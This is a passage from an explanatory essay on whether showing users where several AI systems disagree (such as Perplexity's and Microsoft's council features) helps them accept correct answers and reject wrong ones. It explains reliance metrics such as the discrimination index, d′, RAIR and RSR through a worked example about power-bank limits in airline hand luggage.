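# Showing users where AI systems disagree: does it help them accept correct answers and reject wrong ones?

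## Relying on one AI answer or on several

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini normally give one fluent, confident answer and leave the user to decide whether to act on it. In 2026 Microsoft and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, both began to offer software that sends one question to several AI systems and shows the user where the answers agree and differ. The idea is that systems from different companies may not all make the same mistake, so a disagreement could warn the user that an answer is wrong. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people work with machines, have run few if any experiments that directly test whether this warning helps users. Most of the evidence comes from studies of similar designs.

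Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant, system A, whether she can take a 30,000 milliamp-hour power bank (a portable battery for charging phones) in her hand luggage without the airline's permission. Airlines generally allow batteries of up to 100 watt-hours without approval and require approval for those between 100 and 160. The power bank's cells run at about 3.7 volts, so it holds 30 amp-hours times 3.7 volts, or about 111 watt-hours, and she needs permission. Systems A and B both answer that she can pack it without asking, while system C correctly answers that she must ask the airline first.

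A's "yes" is the proposed answer, which she has to accept or reject. The three systems form the panel, which is split two to one, with the majority wrong. It would be unanimous if all three had given the same answer. If she sees only A's reply, she is in the single-answer condition and has no other answer to compare it with. The reply's wording is little help in judging it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models tend to sound confident by default and cannot reliably express uncertainty, so users are likely to mistake polished writing for reliability.

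With the panel in front of her, she can accept A's answer and pack the battery, reject it and call the airline, or check it first, perhaps by looking for a watt-hour figure on the case. If she checks, she will still have to accept or reject A's answer afterwards, and that final choice is the one that matters.

If her battery instead held 24,000 milliamp-hours, which at 3.7 volts is 88.8 watt-hours, she could carry it without asking. Suppose A and B again answer "yes", this time correctly, while C multiplies by the 5 volts of the USB socket instead of the 3.7 volts of the cells, gets 120 watt-hours, and answers "no". The votes are split as before, but now she should accept the majority answer instead of rejecting it. So she cannot tell from the split alone what to do in any single case. Seeing splits can help her only on average, and only if the systems disagree more often with wrong answers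 than with right ones and she responds to the disagreement.

### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

The traveller's trust in system A is distinct from her reliance on its answer. Ibrahim and colleagues describe trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one has positive expectations of the other party. Reliance is an action. The two are related, but reliance also depends on other motives, such as saving time, reducing work, avoiding risk, or curiosity about what the system can do. A traveller who thinks poorly of AI may still pack the battery because her taxi is waiting, and one who thinks highly of it may still call the airline because she would hate to lose an expensive battery at security.

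This is why a survey showing that people trust or like a display is only weak evidence that it helped them. To learn whether it helped, one has to compare which answers people accepted with which answers were correct. There are four possible outcomes, and there is an example of each in the case of the two batteries.

| | The user accepts it | The user rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed answer is correct ("yes" for the 24,000 mAh battery) | Appropriate reliance: she packs a battery she is free to carry | Under-reliance: she leaves that battery at home for no reason |
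| The proposed answer is incorrect ("yes" for the 30,000 mAh battery) | Over-reliance: she arrives with a battery that needed approval | Appropriate reliance: she turns the answer down and asks the airline |

Over-reliance is accepting an incorrect answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the two errors to Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who in 1997 described the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation as opposite failures. People under-rely when they overrate their own abilities, or when they lose trust in a machine after seeing it fail, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

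The table judges people by outcome, which an experimenter can score without guessing how hard anyone was thinking. By this standard, a traveller who packs the 24,000 mAh battery without thinking lands in a good cell, though she was merely lucky. Ibrahim and colleagues judged the process instead when they counted past cases of over-reliance among 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of things that have gone wrong with AI. They looked for people who had relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation, so they would say the careless traveller over-relied even though she was right. Their own method relied on several AI answers. Three language models labelled the reports, the test was unanimous agreement, and one author validated the labels.

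The table also requires answers that are plainly right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and a long report may contain forty claims, three of them false. The table still works if one applies it to each claim, but people don't ordinarily read that way. An experiment on reliance is much easier to interpret when each question has a known answer and each user sees one proposed answer at a time.

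### What a display can show

Several quite different screens could show users where AI systems disagree, and each would give them different evidence.

The fullest version puts the complete answers side by side, so the traveller sees C's arithmetic as well as its conclusion. With the larger battery, she can notice that C converted the units while A and B merely asserted that power banks are fine. With the smaller one, she can catch C using the wrong voltage if she knows a little about batteries. Of these displays, only this one gives her information she could use to tell the two cases apart. Three short paragraphs take little time to read, but several long reports with citations take much longer, and a user who skims them may learn little more than how many systems gave each answer.

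A vote count, such as two systems answering yes and one answering no, is quick to read. But the count is the same for both batteries, so the traveller can use it only to form a general expectation of how often a two-to-one majority is right. Counting also requires answers that fall into clear groups. If a fourth system replied that she could bring the battery but should mention it at check-in, a person or a program would have to decide whether that was a yes.

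A flag shows even less. It marks that the systems differ, but need not show how many differ or about what. It interrupts people only when there is a disagreement to look at, but when there is no flag, a user may assume the answer is correct. OneAnswerAI, a mobile app that queries models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, includes a feature of this kind. According to Foroudian's promotional listing, *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers*, the app flags disagreements among the three and accepts only information supported by a consensus. Taken literally, and if two out of three counts as a consensus, that rule would reject C's correct answer about the larger battery.

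The last form is a synthesis, in which another AI model reads all the answers and describes where they agree and differ. Done well, this could be the most useful screen of all, since a single sentence ("the answers differ because C converted the capacity to watt-hours and the others did not") would show the traveller exactly what to check. But she also relies on that model to learn where the answers disagree. If it misses a conflict or describes it too vaguely, she will not know about the conflict unless she goes back to the full answers.

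A synthesiser can also settle the conflict, which leaves the user in nearly the same position as someone shown a single answer. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a mode called Critique, in which a GPT model from OpenAI drafts a report and a Claude model from Anthropic reviews and improves it. The two models may well have disagreed, but the reader gets only the finished report.

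### Two products

Perplexity announced Model Council on 5 February 2026. The user picks three models and types one question, and each model answers independently. Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models* reports that a synthesiser then compiles the three outputs into a table showing where the models agree, where they diverge, and which points only one of them raised. The user can also open each full answer separately. Metro Libre's *Perplexity reúne un Consejo de modelos de IA* adds that the synthesiser writes one combined answer that resolves conflicts among the three but still marks where they differed. The user sees this synthesis first, so how much of the disagreement she sees will depend on whether she opens the full answers.

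In its launch post for Model Council, reproduced in LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026), Perplexity promises "a more accurate, higher‑confidence answer". Metro Libre quotes the company as saying that users can move faster and with more confidence when the models agree, and know to dig deeper when they disagree. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that agreement is a good sign of correctness and that people who see a disagreement will dig deeper. LeBigData warns that a result on which several models agree can look more reliable than it is.

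At launch, Perplexity limited Model Council to subscribers of its Max plan, on the web only. Max costs $200 a month or $2,000 a year, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's 'teammates' are the company's AI agents for daily work tasks*, which makes Model Council too expensive to be a mass-market safeguard. Business customers on Enterprise Max also have it, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. Perplexity talked about extending it to the cheaper Pro plan, but *Trying Out Perplexity Max* (2026), by a blogger who bought a month of Max on the resale market, still described it as a Max-only feature in June. It is unclear whether Perplexity has widened access since then.

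Microsoft added its version on 30 March 2026 to Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes long research reports for office workers. Microsoft calls it Council, though the menu lists it as Model Council, the name Perplexity was already using. It runs two models, while Perplexity's runs three. In the announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, Microsoft employee gauravanand (2026) explains that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report at the same time. A separate judge model then reads both and writes a "cover letter", a summary of where the reports agree, where they diverge in magnitude, framing or interpretation, and what each contributes that the other lacks. Users can still read both full reports.

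Because Council shows answers from two models, its users cannot settle a disagreement by following the majority. In the battery example, a user would see one yes and one no, and would have to weigh the reasons, consult the judge model's letter, or check for herself. With three models, she would always be tempted to follow the majority, which is wrong about the 30,000 mAh battery.

Access to Council is narrower than the announcement might suggest. Microsoft requires a Copilot licence, an administrator who has allowed Anthropic's models, and membership of Frontier, its programme for trying experimental features early. Council has no separate switch and is turned on together with report generation by Claude, according to Microsoft's *MC1265765* (2026), a notice to administrators. Microsoft's roadmap entry, *RM553213* (2026), moved general release from July to December 2026, and its 4 August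 version still gave the status as "in development". Microsoft does not seem to enforce the access requirements fully, since Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* reports that the option had already appeared on one of Office Watch's test accounts with an ordinary business plan.

Microsoft, too, tells users of Council that they can compare perspectives and choose an output "with higher confidence", and in its roadmap entry it extends the promise to high-stakes decisions. Its announcement gives measurements only for Critique. On DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks graded by a language model, Researcher with Critique scored 7 points higher than the best system in the benchmark's own paper. A DRACO score for Council would measure the quality of its reports, but not whether it helps users accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, because no users take part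 in the benchmark.

Confidence can rise for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. If a display made the traveller surer of everything she read, she would pack both the 24,000 mAh battery, which she is free to carry, and the 30,000 mAh one, which would cause trouble at security. If it made her suspicious of everything, she would leave both at home. Neither display would make her better at telling the two answers apart, which is the ability that the discrimination index, Δ, measures by subtracting the acceptance rate for incorrect answers from the rate for correct ones. A good display has to improve both rates. Do users who see the panel accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the incorrect ones than users who see one confident answer alone, when both groups get the same questions and the same proposed answers?

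## The discrimination index Δ and what it rewards

Suppose researchers put many battery questions to many travellers and record which proposed answers they accept. Some of the answers are correct, like the "yes" for the 24,000 mAh power bank, and others are incorrect, like the "yes" for the 30,000 mAh one. Let H be the share of correct answers that the travellers accept, and F the share of incorrect answers that they accept. The discrimination index is the difference between the two:

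Δ = P(accept | correct) − P(accept | incorrect) = H − F

Here P(accept | correct) is the probability that a user accepts an answer, given that the answer is correct.

In a hypothetical experiment, one group of travellers sees a single confident answer and accepts 95% of the correct answers and 80% of the incorrect ones, so Δ = 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. A second group sees the same answers along with a panel and accepts 80% of the correct answers and 50% of the incorrect ones, so Δ = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The panel doubled Δ, but the second group also rejected four times as many correct answers, 20% instead of 5%. A traveller who cares mostly about not leaving her battery at home may have been better off without the panel.

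### What the scale means

Δ runs from −1 to 1. A traveller who accepts every correct answer and no incorrect one scores 1, and one who does the reverse scores −1. Δ is 0 if she accepts everything, because H and F are both 1, or if she rejects everything, because both are 0. She would also score 0 on average if she accepted answers at random, whether half of them or nine in ten. A display therefore cannot raise Δ just by making people more trusting or more suspicious.

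Doctors have used the same formula since 1950, when the statistician William Youden proposed it for rating diagnostic tests. Youden's J is a test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it identifies as ill) plus its specificity (the share of healthy people it identifies as healthy) minus 1. Δ is J for a user treated as a test for correct answers, with acceptance as a positive result. The user's sensitivity is H and specificity is 1 − F, so J = H + (1 − F) − 1 = H − F.

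*Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* rearranges J in a way that gives Δ a more concrete meaning. Suppose a traveller in the panel group owns both power banks, gets a "yes" for each, and decides about each one separately. The chance that she packs the permitted battery and questions the other is 0.80 × 0.50, or 0.40. The chance that she does the reverse is 0.20 × 0.50, or 0.10. Δ is the difference, 0.30. In the remaining cases she packs both or questions both, which adds nothing to Δ.

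Experiments on reliance seldom report this difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 of them and listed ten objective metrics, none of which is H − F. Thirteen of the experiments measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would see that the hypothetical panel cut F from 0.80 to 0.50 but miss the correct answers that people stopped accepting.

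*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) defines the nearest published equivalents of H and F, a hit rate for following correct AI advice and a false alarm rate for following incorrect advice. It pools ten datasets of yes-or-no judgements on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake reviews. Like RAIR and RSR, two common measures of relative reliance, its rates cover only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI. In those cases people switched to correct advice 34% of the time and to incorrect advice 20% of the time, a difference of 0.14.

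The difference is larger if one counts every case. The AI was right in 77% of cases. People initially disagreed with it when it was right in 21% of all cases, and when it was wrong in 13%. Assuming, as Berger and colleagues do, that nobody abandons an answer the AI shares, H is about 0.82 and F about 0.55, so Δ is about 0.27. Much of that comes from people who agreed with the AI before they saw its advice. Either way of counting is defensible, but someone asking an assistant about a battery has usually not committed to an answer first, so Δ covers all the proposed answers, including those she would have reached on her own.

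Δ can also be close to zero in real experiments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had a language model advise them, sometimes in favor of the right option and sometimes the wrong one. When the model simply named an option without arguing for it, the researchers found no sign that true advice persuaded people more than false advice did. In full conversations, true advice was more persuasive only for people who were already very confident of their own answers. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. People who know that little about a question have almost nothing to check the advice against, so a second or third AI answer might be useful to them.

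### Three ways to raise Δ

A display can double Δ from 0.15 to 0.30 in quite different ways. The figures are again hypothetical.

| Change in what users accept | H | F |
|---|---|---|
| More correct answers and fewer incorrect ones | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.67 |
| Fewer of both, with the larger fall for incorrect answers | 0.95 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.50 |
| More of both, with the larger rise for correct answers | 0.50 → 0.85 | 0.35 → 0.55 |

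Only the change in the top row fits the claim that a display helps people accept correct answers more often and incorrect ones less often. In the middle row, people became more cautious, especially about incorrect answers. In the bottom row, they became more trusting and now accept over half of the incorrect answers instead of about a third. The change in the bottom row is possible only if users start out sceptical. If people already accept 80% of incorrect answers and continue to accept at least that many, Δ cannot exceed 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20.

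H and F are hard to move in opposite directions because anything that changes a user's general trust tends to move both the same way. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people reported their trust in an AI assistant as they worked. The higher their trust at a given moment, the more they over-relied on the assistant's next answer (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task) and the less they under-relied on it (−0.74 to −0.90). Higher trust therefore went with a higher H and a higher F. These correlations don't prove that raising someone's trust would raise both, but it probably would.

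In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI system's estimate of a used car's price. Some people also saw the separate assessments from photographs and specifications on which the system had based its estimate. They followed the estimate more often than the others did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and were no better at telling right estimates from wrong ones.

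*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that come closer to the upper rows. Neither involved a panel, but both tested the effect of giving people more than an answer. In one, 80 science and engineering students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw only the AI's answer chose it 62.5% of the time when it was right. When it was wrong, they rejected it and found the correct answer 27.5% of the time. For students who also read the AI's explanation, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%.

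This looks like the top row of the table, but the recovery rate gives only an upper bound on F. Cohen and colleagues counted a "recovery" from an AI error only if the student chose the correct option, so a student who rejected the AI's wrong answer and picked another wrong one did not count. The upper bound fell from 0.725 to 0.525. F itself probably fell too, but part of the rise in recoveries could have come from the explanation helping students who would have rejected the AI's answer anyway to choose the correct one.

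The other experiment used visual puzzles, and its results look more like the middle row. Students who saw the AI's answer with a written explanation accepted 84.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 16.2% of its errors. Students who instead saw the AI's estimated probability for each option accepted 75.8% of its correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of its errors. With only 20 students in each condition, neither difference was statistically significant, and the two conditions also used different AI models. Even if the figures were exact, a designer would need to know how often the AI would be wrong to choose between the two displays.

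### How often the AI is right

The base rate, π, is the share of proposed answers that are correct. A user makes a right decision when she accepts a correct answer or rejects an incorrect one, so:

Share of right decisions = πH + (1 − π)(1 − F)

For the hypothetical battery experiment, with H and F fixed, 1,000 decisions would turn out as follows.

| | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted | Right decisions |
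|---|---|---|---|
| π = 0.9, single answer | 45 | 80 | 875 |
| π = 0.9, panel | 180 | 50 | 770 |
| π = 0.5, single answer | 25 | 400 | 575 |
| π = 0.5, panel | 100 | 250 | 650 |

When the AI is right nine times in ten, the panel leads to 105 more wrong decisions per thousand than the other display, even though its Δ is twice as high. It prevents 30 wrong acceptances but causes 135 wrong rejections. When the AI is right only half the time, the panel prevents 150 wrong acceptances and causes 75 wrong rejections, so people make 75 fewer wrong decisions per thousand.

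The two displays lead to the same share of correct decisions when π is 2/3. Moving from the single answer to the panel lowers H by 0.15 and F by 0.30, so the panel leads to more correct decisions when 0.30 × (1 − π) is greater than 0.15 × π, which is true for any π below 2/3. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the AI was right 77% of the time. At that rate, people would make 77.8% of their decisions correctly with the single answer and 73.1% with the panel.

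Researchers often choose the base rate themselves, which affects how their results should be read. Cohen and colleagues picked questions so that the AI would be right exactly 60% of the time, to get enough AI errors to study. At that rate, the hypothetical panel does better than the single answer, by 68% to 65%. A team that ran such an experiment could truthfully report that the panel improved people's decisions, even though users whose assistant is right 90% of the time would do worse with it. The same reversal appears with real figures from the visual puzzles. At the experiment's base rate, students who saw probabilities solved 60.5% of the puzzles, against about 57% for those who saw explanations. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and the students had behaved the same way, those who saw explanations would have done better, by about 77% to 72%.

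They might well have behaved differently. Jones and colleagues found that people who learned after each question whether they had been right later followed an adviser with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. As people get used to an accurate assistant, H and F may both rise. Calculations that change π but hold H and F fixed are therefore best for comparing displays over a modest range of base rates, and less reliable for predicting what people will do with a much better or worse AI.

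Replacing Δ with the share of right decisions can reward users who accept every answer. At π = 0.9, a user who does this without reading the answers is right 90% of the time, more often than either group in the battery experiment, though her Δ is 0. Mishra and colleagues make a similar point about the accuracy of people working with AI. It can rise because people adopt correct advice more often or because they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and the accuracy figure alone does not distinguish between the two.

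### What each mistake costs

So far both kinds of mistake have counted equally, but they may cost the traveller different amounts. Suppose that wrongly leaving the 24,000 mAh battery at home means renting one at the airport for $10, and that wrongly packing the 30,000 mAh one means surrendering a $40 battery at security. At π = 0.9, mistakes would cost the single-answer group $3,650 per thousand decisions (80 lost batteries and 45 rentals) and the panel group $3,800 (50 lost batteries and 180 rentals), so the single answer is still slightly better. If the larger battery is worth $60, the totals become $5,250 and $4,800, and the panel is better.

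The general rule is short. If a display lowers both H and F, it is worth having when

(cost of accepting an incorrect answer) ÷ (cost of rejecting a correct one) > [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [(fall in H) ÷ (fall in F)]

In the battery experiment, the last bracket is 0.15 ÷ 0.30, or one half. The panel is worth showing if a wrong acceptance is more than half as bad as a wrong rejection at π = 0.5, more than 4.5 times as bad at π = 0.9, and more than 49.5 times as bad at π = 0.99. As AI systems become more accurate, a display that makes people reject correct answers becomes harder to justify, unless the remaining errors are very harmful. Someone asking which drugs are safe to take together might accept fifty unnecessary calls to a pharmacist to avoid one dangerous mistake, but someone asking which film won an award in 1994 wouldn't accept fifty unnecessary checks to avoid one wrong answer.

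Choosing the display with the higher Δ still involves a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Smits (2010) proved this for medical tests in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. He showed that Youden's index, J, counts the two errors equally only when half the people tested are ill. Youden had written that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives" and does not depend on how many people are ill. If a quarter of them are ill, a doctor who picks the cut-off with the highest J treats one missed illness as being as bad as three false alarms. If three-quarters are ill, the weights are reversed. Smits doubts that any doctor's values change like this from one group of patients to another.

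By the same algebra, ranking displays by Δ matches ranking them by the harm from users' errors only if accepting a wrong answer does π ÷ (1 − π) times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. At π = 0.9 the ratio is nine, which may be too low for questions about drug interactions and is surely too high for questions about film awards. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes the stakes explicit by scoring people on the payoffs from their decisions. It also separates what people lose by relying on the AI too much or too little overall from what they lose by failing to tell its good advice from its bad. This is a better basis for choosing a display if the designer knows the payoffs, but the makers of a general-purpose assistant, which gets questions about both drugs and films, usually don't know them.

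How much harm a wrong rejection does also depends on what the user does next. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) considered a case where an aid is right 70% of the time and a user working alone is right 60% of the time. A user who rejects the aid's advice has less time left to solve the problem and then succeeds only 40% of the time. If she accepts half the advice regardless of whether it is correct, she is right 55% of the time, which is worse than the 60% she would get by ignoring the aid. If she accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the incorrect, her Δ rises from 0 to 0.40 and her success rate rises to 66%.

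Lehner and colleagues present this as a moderate reward for a moderate ability to discriminate. It is an improvement, but 66% is still below the 70% she would get by accepting everything, which gives a Δ of 0. To beat the aid, she has to discriminate better than this or find the right answer herself more often. In another of their examples, the aid is right only 55% of the time, and the user accepts 90% of its correct advice and 10% of its incorrect advice. She succeeds 68% of the time, more often than either she or the aid would alone.

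Unlike that user, the traveller can call the airline. If she rejects a correct answer about her battery, the airline will probably tell her that she can pack it, and she will have lost only the time it took to call. The panel's extra rejections could do much more harm to someone who has no airline to call and would replace the AI's answer with a guess.

Readers can't work out any of this from Δ alone. Groups with H and F of 0.95 and 0.65, 0.80 and 0.50, or 0.35 and 0.05 all have a Δ of 0.30. At a base rate of one half, all three also make the right decision 65% of the time. At a base rate of 0.9, the figures are 89%, 77% and 41%. Experimenters therefore need to report H and F beside Δ. This should take little extra work, since Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often measure reliance on good and bad AI outputs separately. A pharmacist and a film fan can then each apply their own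 base rate and decide how much each kind of error matters to them, and they may reasonably choose different displays.

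## How Δ differs from other measures of reliance

In the hypothetical battery experiment, the panel doubled Δ from 0.15 to 0.30. For the same users, d′ ("d-prime"), psychologists' standard measure of how well a person tells two kinds of things apart, rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. Δ rose much more than d′ because the panel mostly made people more cautious. When people start out accepting nearly everything, extra caution raises Δ but barely changes d′.

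### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, the source of d′, splits a decision like the traveller's into two parts: how convincing she finds the AI's answer, and how convincing an answer must be for her to accept it. Correct answers are more convincing on average, but some incorrect ones are more convincing than some correct ones. In the simplest version of the theory, convincingness follows a bell curve for correct answers and another of the same width, but with a lower mean, for incorrect ones.

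Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that she accepts answers readily, and a positive c means that she is hard to convince. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the usual formulas:

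d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.80) ≈ 0.84 and z(0.95) ≈ 1.64. For the single-answer group, d′ = 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80 and c = −1.24. For the panel group, d′ = 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 and c = −0.42. If the panel had changed only the threshold, c, and left d′ at 0.80, H would have been about 0.79 and F about 0.51, for a Δ of 0.29. Nearly all of the rise in Δ from 0.15 to 0.30 therefore comes from users being more cautious.

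A user with a constant d′ of 0.80 can have very different values of Δ, depending on how readily she accepts answers.

| H | F | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

When a user accepts nearly everything, her threshold is so low that many incorrect answers lie close to it but few correct ones do. If she raises it a little, she rejects many more incorrect answers and few more correct ones, so Δ rises. Δ keeps rising until the threshold reaches the midpoint between the curves. Beyond that point, raising it rejects correct answers faster than incorrect ones, so Δ falls. The z function compensates by stretching the scale near its ends, so a rise in H from 0.95 to 0.99 adds about as much to d′ as a rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

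So growing more suspicious leaves Δ at zero only for a user who cannot tell correct from incorrect answers at all. A user who has some ability to tell them apart, and who starts out accepting too many answers, can raise her Δ just by becoming more cautious. A designer might be able to encourage the same caution without paying to run three AI systems, though this may not be easy. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that general warnings about AI errors had the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues they reviewed.

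### The case for keeping Δ

One reason to use Δ instead of d′ is that Δ is easier to read. It is a difference in percentage points, while a d′ of 0.84 means little to anyone who hasn't studied signal detection theory.

d′ also depends on the two bell curves having equal widths, which an experimenter cannot check from one H and one F. If, in the battery experiment, the curve for correct answers were 5% wider than the curve for incorrect ones, a shift in the threshold would produce both groups' acceptance rates exactly, with no change in anyone's ability to tell the answers apart. The rise in d′ from 0.80 to 0.84 could therefore come entirely from wrongly assuming equal widths.

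d′ also breaks down when someone accepts every correct answer or no incorrect ones, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. Researchers usually patch this by adjusting the counts. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. With that correction, a user who accepts five correct answers out of five gets an H of 0.917, and one who accepts twenty out of twenty gets 0.976. The second user's d′ is 0.6 higher for the same F, simply because she answered more questions. That is a big distortion when the values of interest are around 0.8.

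Most importantly, H and F determine what happens to people. If the traveller leaves the 30,000 mAh battery at home, she keeps it, whether she spotted the mistake or was more wary than usual. d′ alone is not enough to calculate the number of wrong decisions or the harm they do.

Researchers can still use d′ and c to explain a change in Δ. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people who used "recommendation-driven" AI were about as accurate overall as those who used a "hypothesis-driven" design, but required less evidence before deciding. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this shift, which also occurred among people with expertise in the subject.

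### Measures that need a first answer

Most experiments on reliance have two steps. The participant answers a question alone, then sees the AI's advice and may change her answer. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for five measures that such experiments commonly report:

- Agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice.
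- Switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer.
- Accuracy after initial disagreement is the share of those same disagreements that end with a correct answer.
- RAIR, or relative AI reliance, covers cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which she switches to the correct answer.
- RSR, or relative self-reliance, covers cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which she keeps her correct answer.

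The pooled datasets of Berger and colleagues can supply all five. The figures below are scaled to 1,000 decisions and again assume that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with.

| | Agreed from the start | Disagreed, then switched | Disagreed and did not switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (770) | 560 | 71 | 139 |
| AI wrong (230) | 100 | 26 | 104 |

People's final decisions matched the AI's answer 757 times, an agreement fraction of 76%, but in 660 of those decisions the person had chosen that answer before seeing the AI's. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues argue in *Under what influence* that such figures measure agreement, not reliance. In their four medical studies, clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but their influence index, which subtracts agreement before the advice from agreement after it, never exceeded 0.27.

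The switch fraction is 29%, or 97 switches in 340 disagreements. It leaves out people who agreed with the AI from the start, but it counts the 71 good switches and the 26 bad ones alike. Accuracy after initial disagreement, which is 51%, does distinguish good switches from bad ones. But like the share of right decisions, it can give a high score to people who accept everything. The AI was right in 210 of the 340 disagreements, so someone who always switched to the AI's answer would score 62%.

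Mishra and colleagues encountered a similar problem in their study of used-car prices. Written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one display and 3.8 in another. But people overrode the AI's wrong estimates 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI also did not detectably depend on whether the AI was right. Mishra and colleagues therefore warn against treating the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

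### How RAIR and RSR relate to Δ

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). They objected to acceptance rates because a person who has already reached the correct answer may accept matching advice without judging it. They also saw an ethical difference between an AI that leads someone to abandon a correct answer and one that agrees with a mistake she would have made anyway. Their two measures therefore use only cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ and one of them is correct.

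On questions with two options, RAIR and RSR together give Δ for those cases. If the user disagrees with the AI and the AI is right, she must have been wrong. Accepting its answer means switching to the correct one, so H = RAIR. If she disagrees and the AI is wrong, she must have been right. Rejecting its answer means keeping her own, so 1 − F = RSR. Therefore:

Δ = H − F = RAIR − (1 − RSR) = RAIR + RSR − 1

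In the pooled data, 0.34 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.14, as before. Someone who never changes her mind has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, so a high RSR alone could reflect either good judgment of advice or stubbornness.

The identity holds for tasks such as deciding whether an online review is genuine or deceptive, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses with RAIR and RSR. It fails for He and colleagues' logic questions, which had four options. A participant might choose B when the AI recommends C and the answer is D. If she sticks with B, she has rejected an incorrect answer, which lowers F, but the case does not count towards RSR because her initial answer was also wrong.

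### What users already know

Over all decisions, including those in which the user agreed from the start, Δ also reflects what she knew before she saw any advice. Let a be the share of the AI's correct answers that she had already chosen, and b the share of its incorrect answers that she had already chosen. With two options, and if she never abandons an answer that the AI shares:

H = a + (1 − a) × RAIR

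F = b + (1 − b) × (1 − RSR)

In the pooled data, a is 560 ÷ 770, or 0.73, and b is 100 ÷ 230, or 0.43. If people had ignored the advice and kept their first answers, Δ would have been 0.29. With the advice it was about 0.27. The figures are rounded, so the small drop means little, but the advice did not raise Δ. People switched to correct advice more readily than to incorrect advice. However, their first answers had differed from 57% of the AI's wrong answers and only 27% of its right ones, so F had more room to rise. F rose by about 11 percentage points and H by about 9.

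People still benefited from the advice because the AI was usually right. They made 735 correct decisions per thousand instead of the 690 they would have made alone. Δ alone would therefore be a poor measure of whether an AI adviser is worth having. It is better suited to comparing two displays of the same answers. If an experimenter randomly assigns people to the displays, both groups should have similar prior knowledge, so a difference in Δ could come from prior knowledge only by chance.

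RAIR and RSR reveal more about how people respond to advice, but collecting a first answer has drawbacks. Only 130 of the 1,000 pooled decisions count towards RSR, and Campagner and colleagues point out that rates based on fewer cases have wider margins of error. Asking for a first answer may also change how people behave. In earlier research described by He and colleagues, Zana Buçinca and her co-workers used this step, among others, to reduce over-reliance. Measuring RAIR and RSR may therefore make participants warier than the traveller, who types her question and reads the reply without first writing down a guess.

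### Discrimination and calibration

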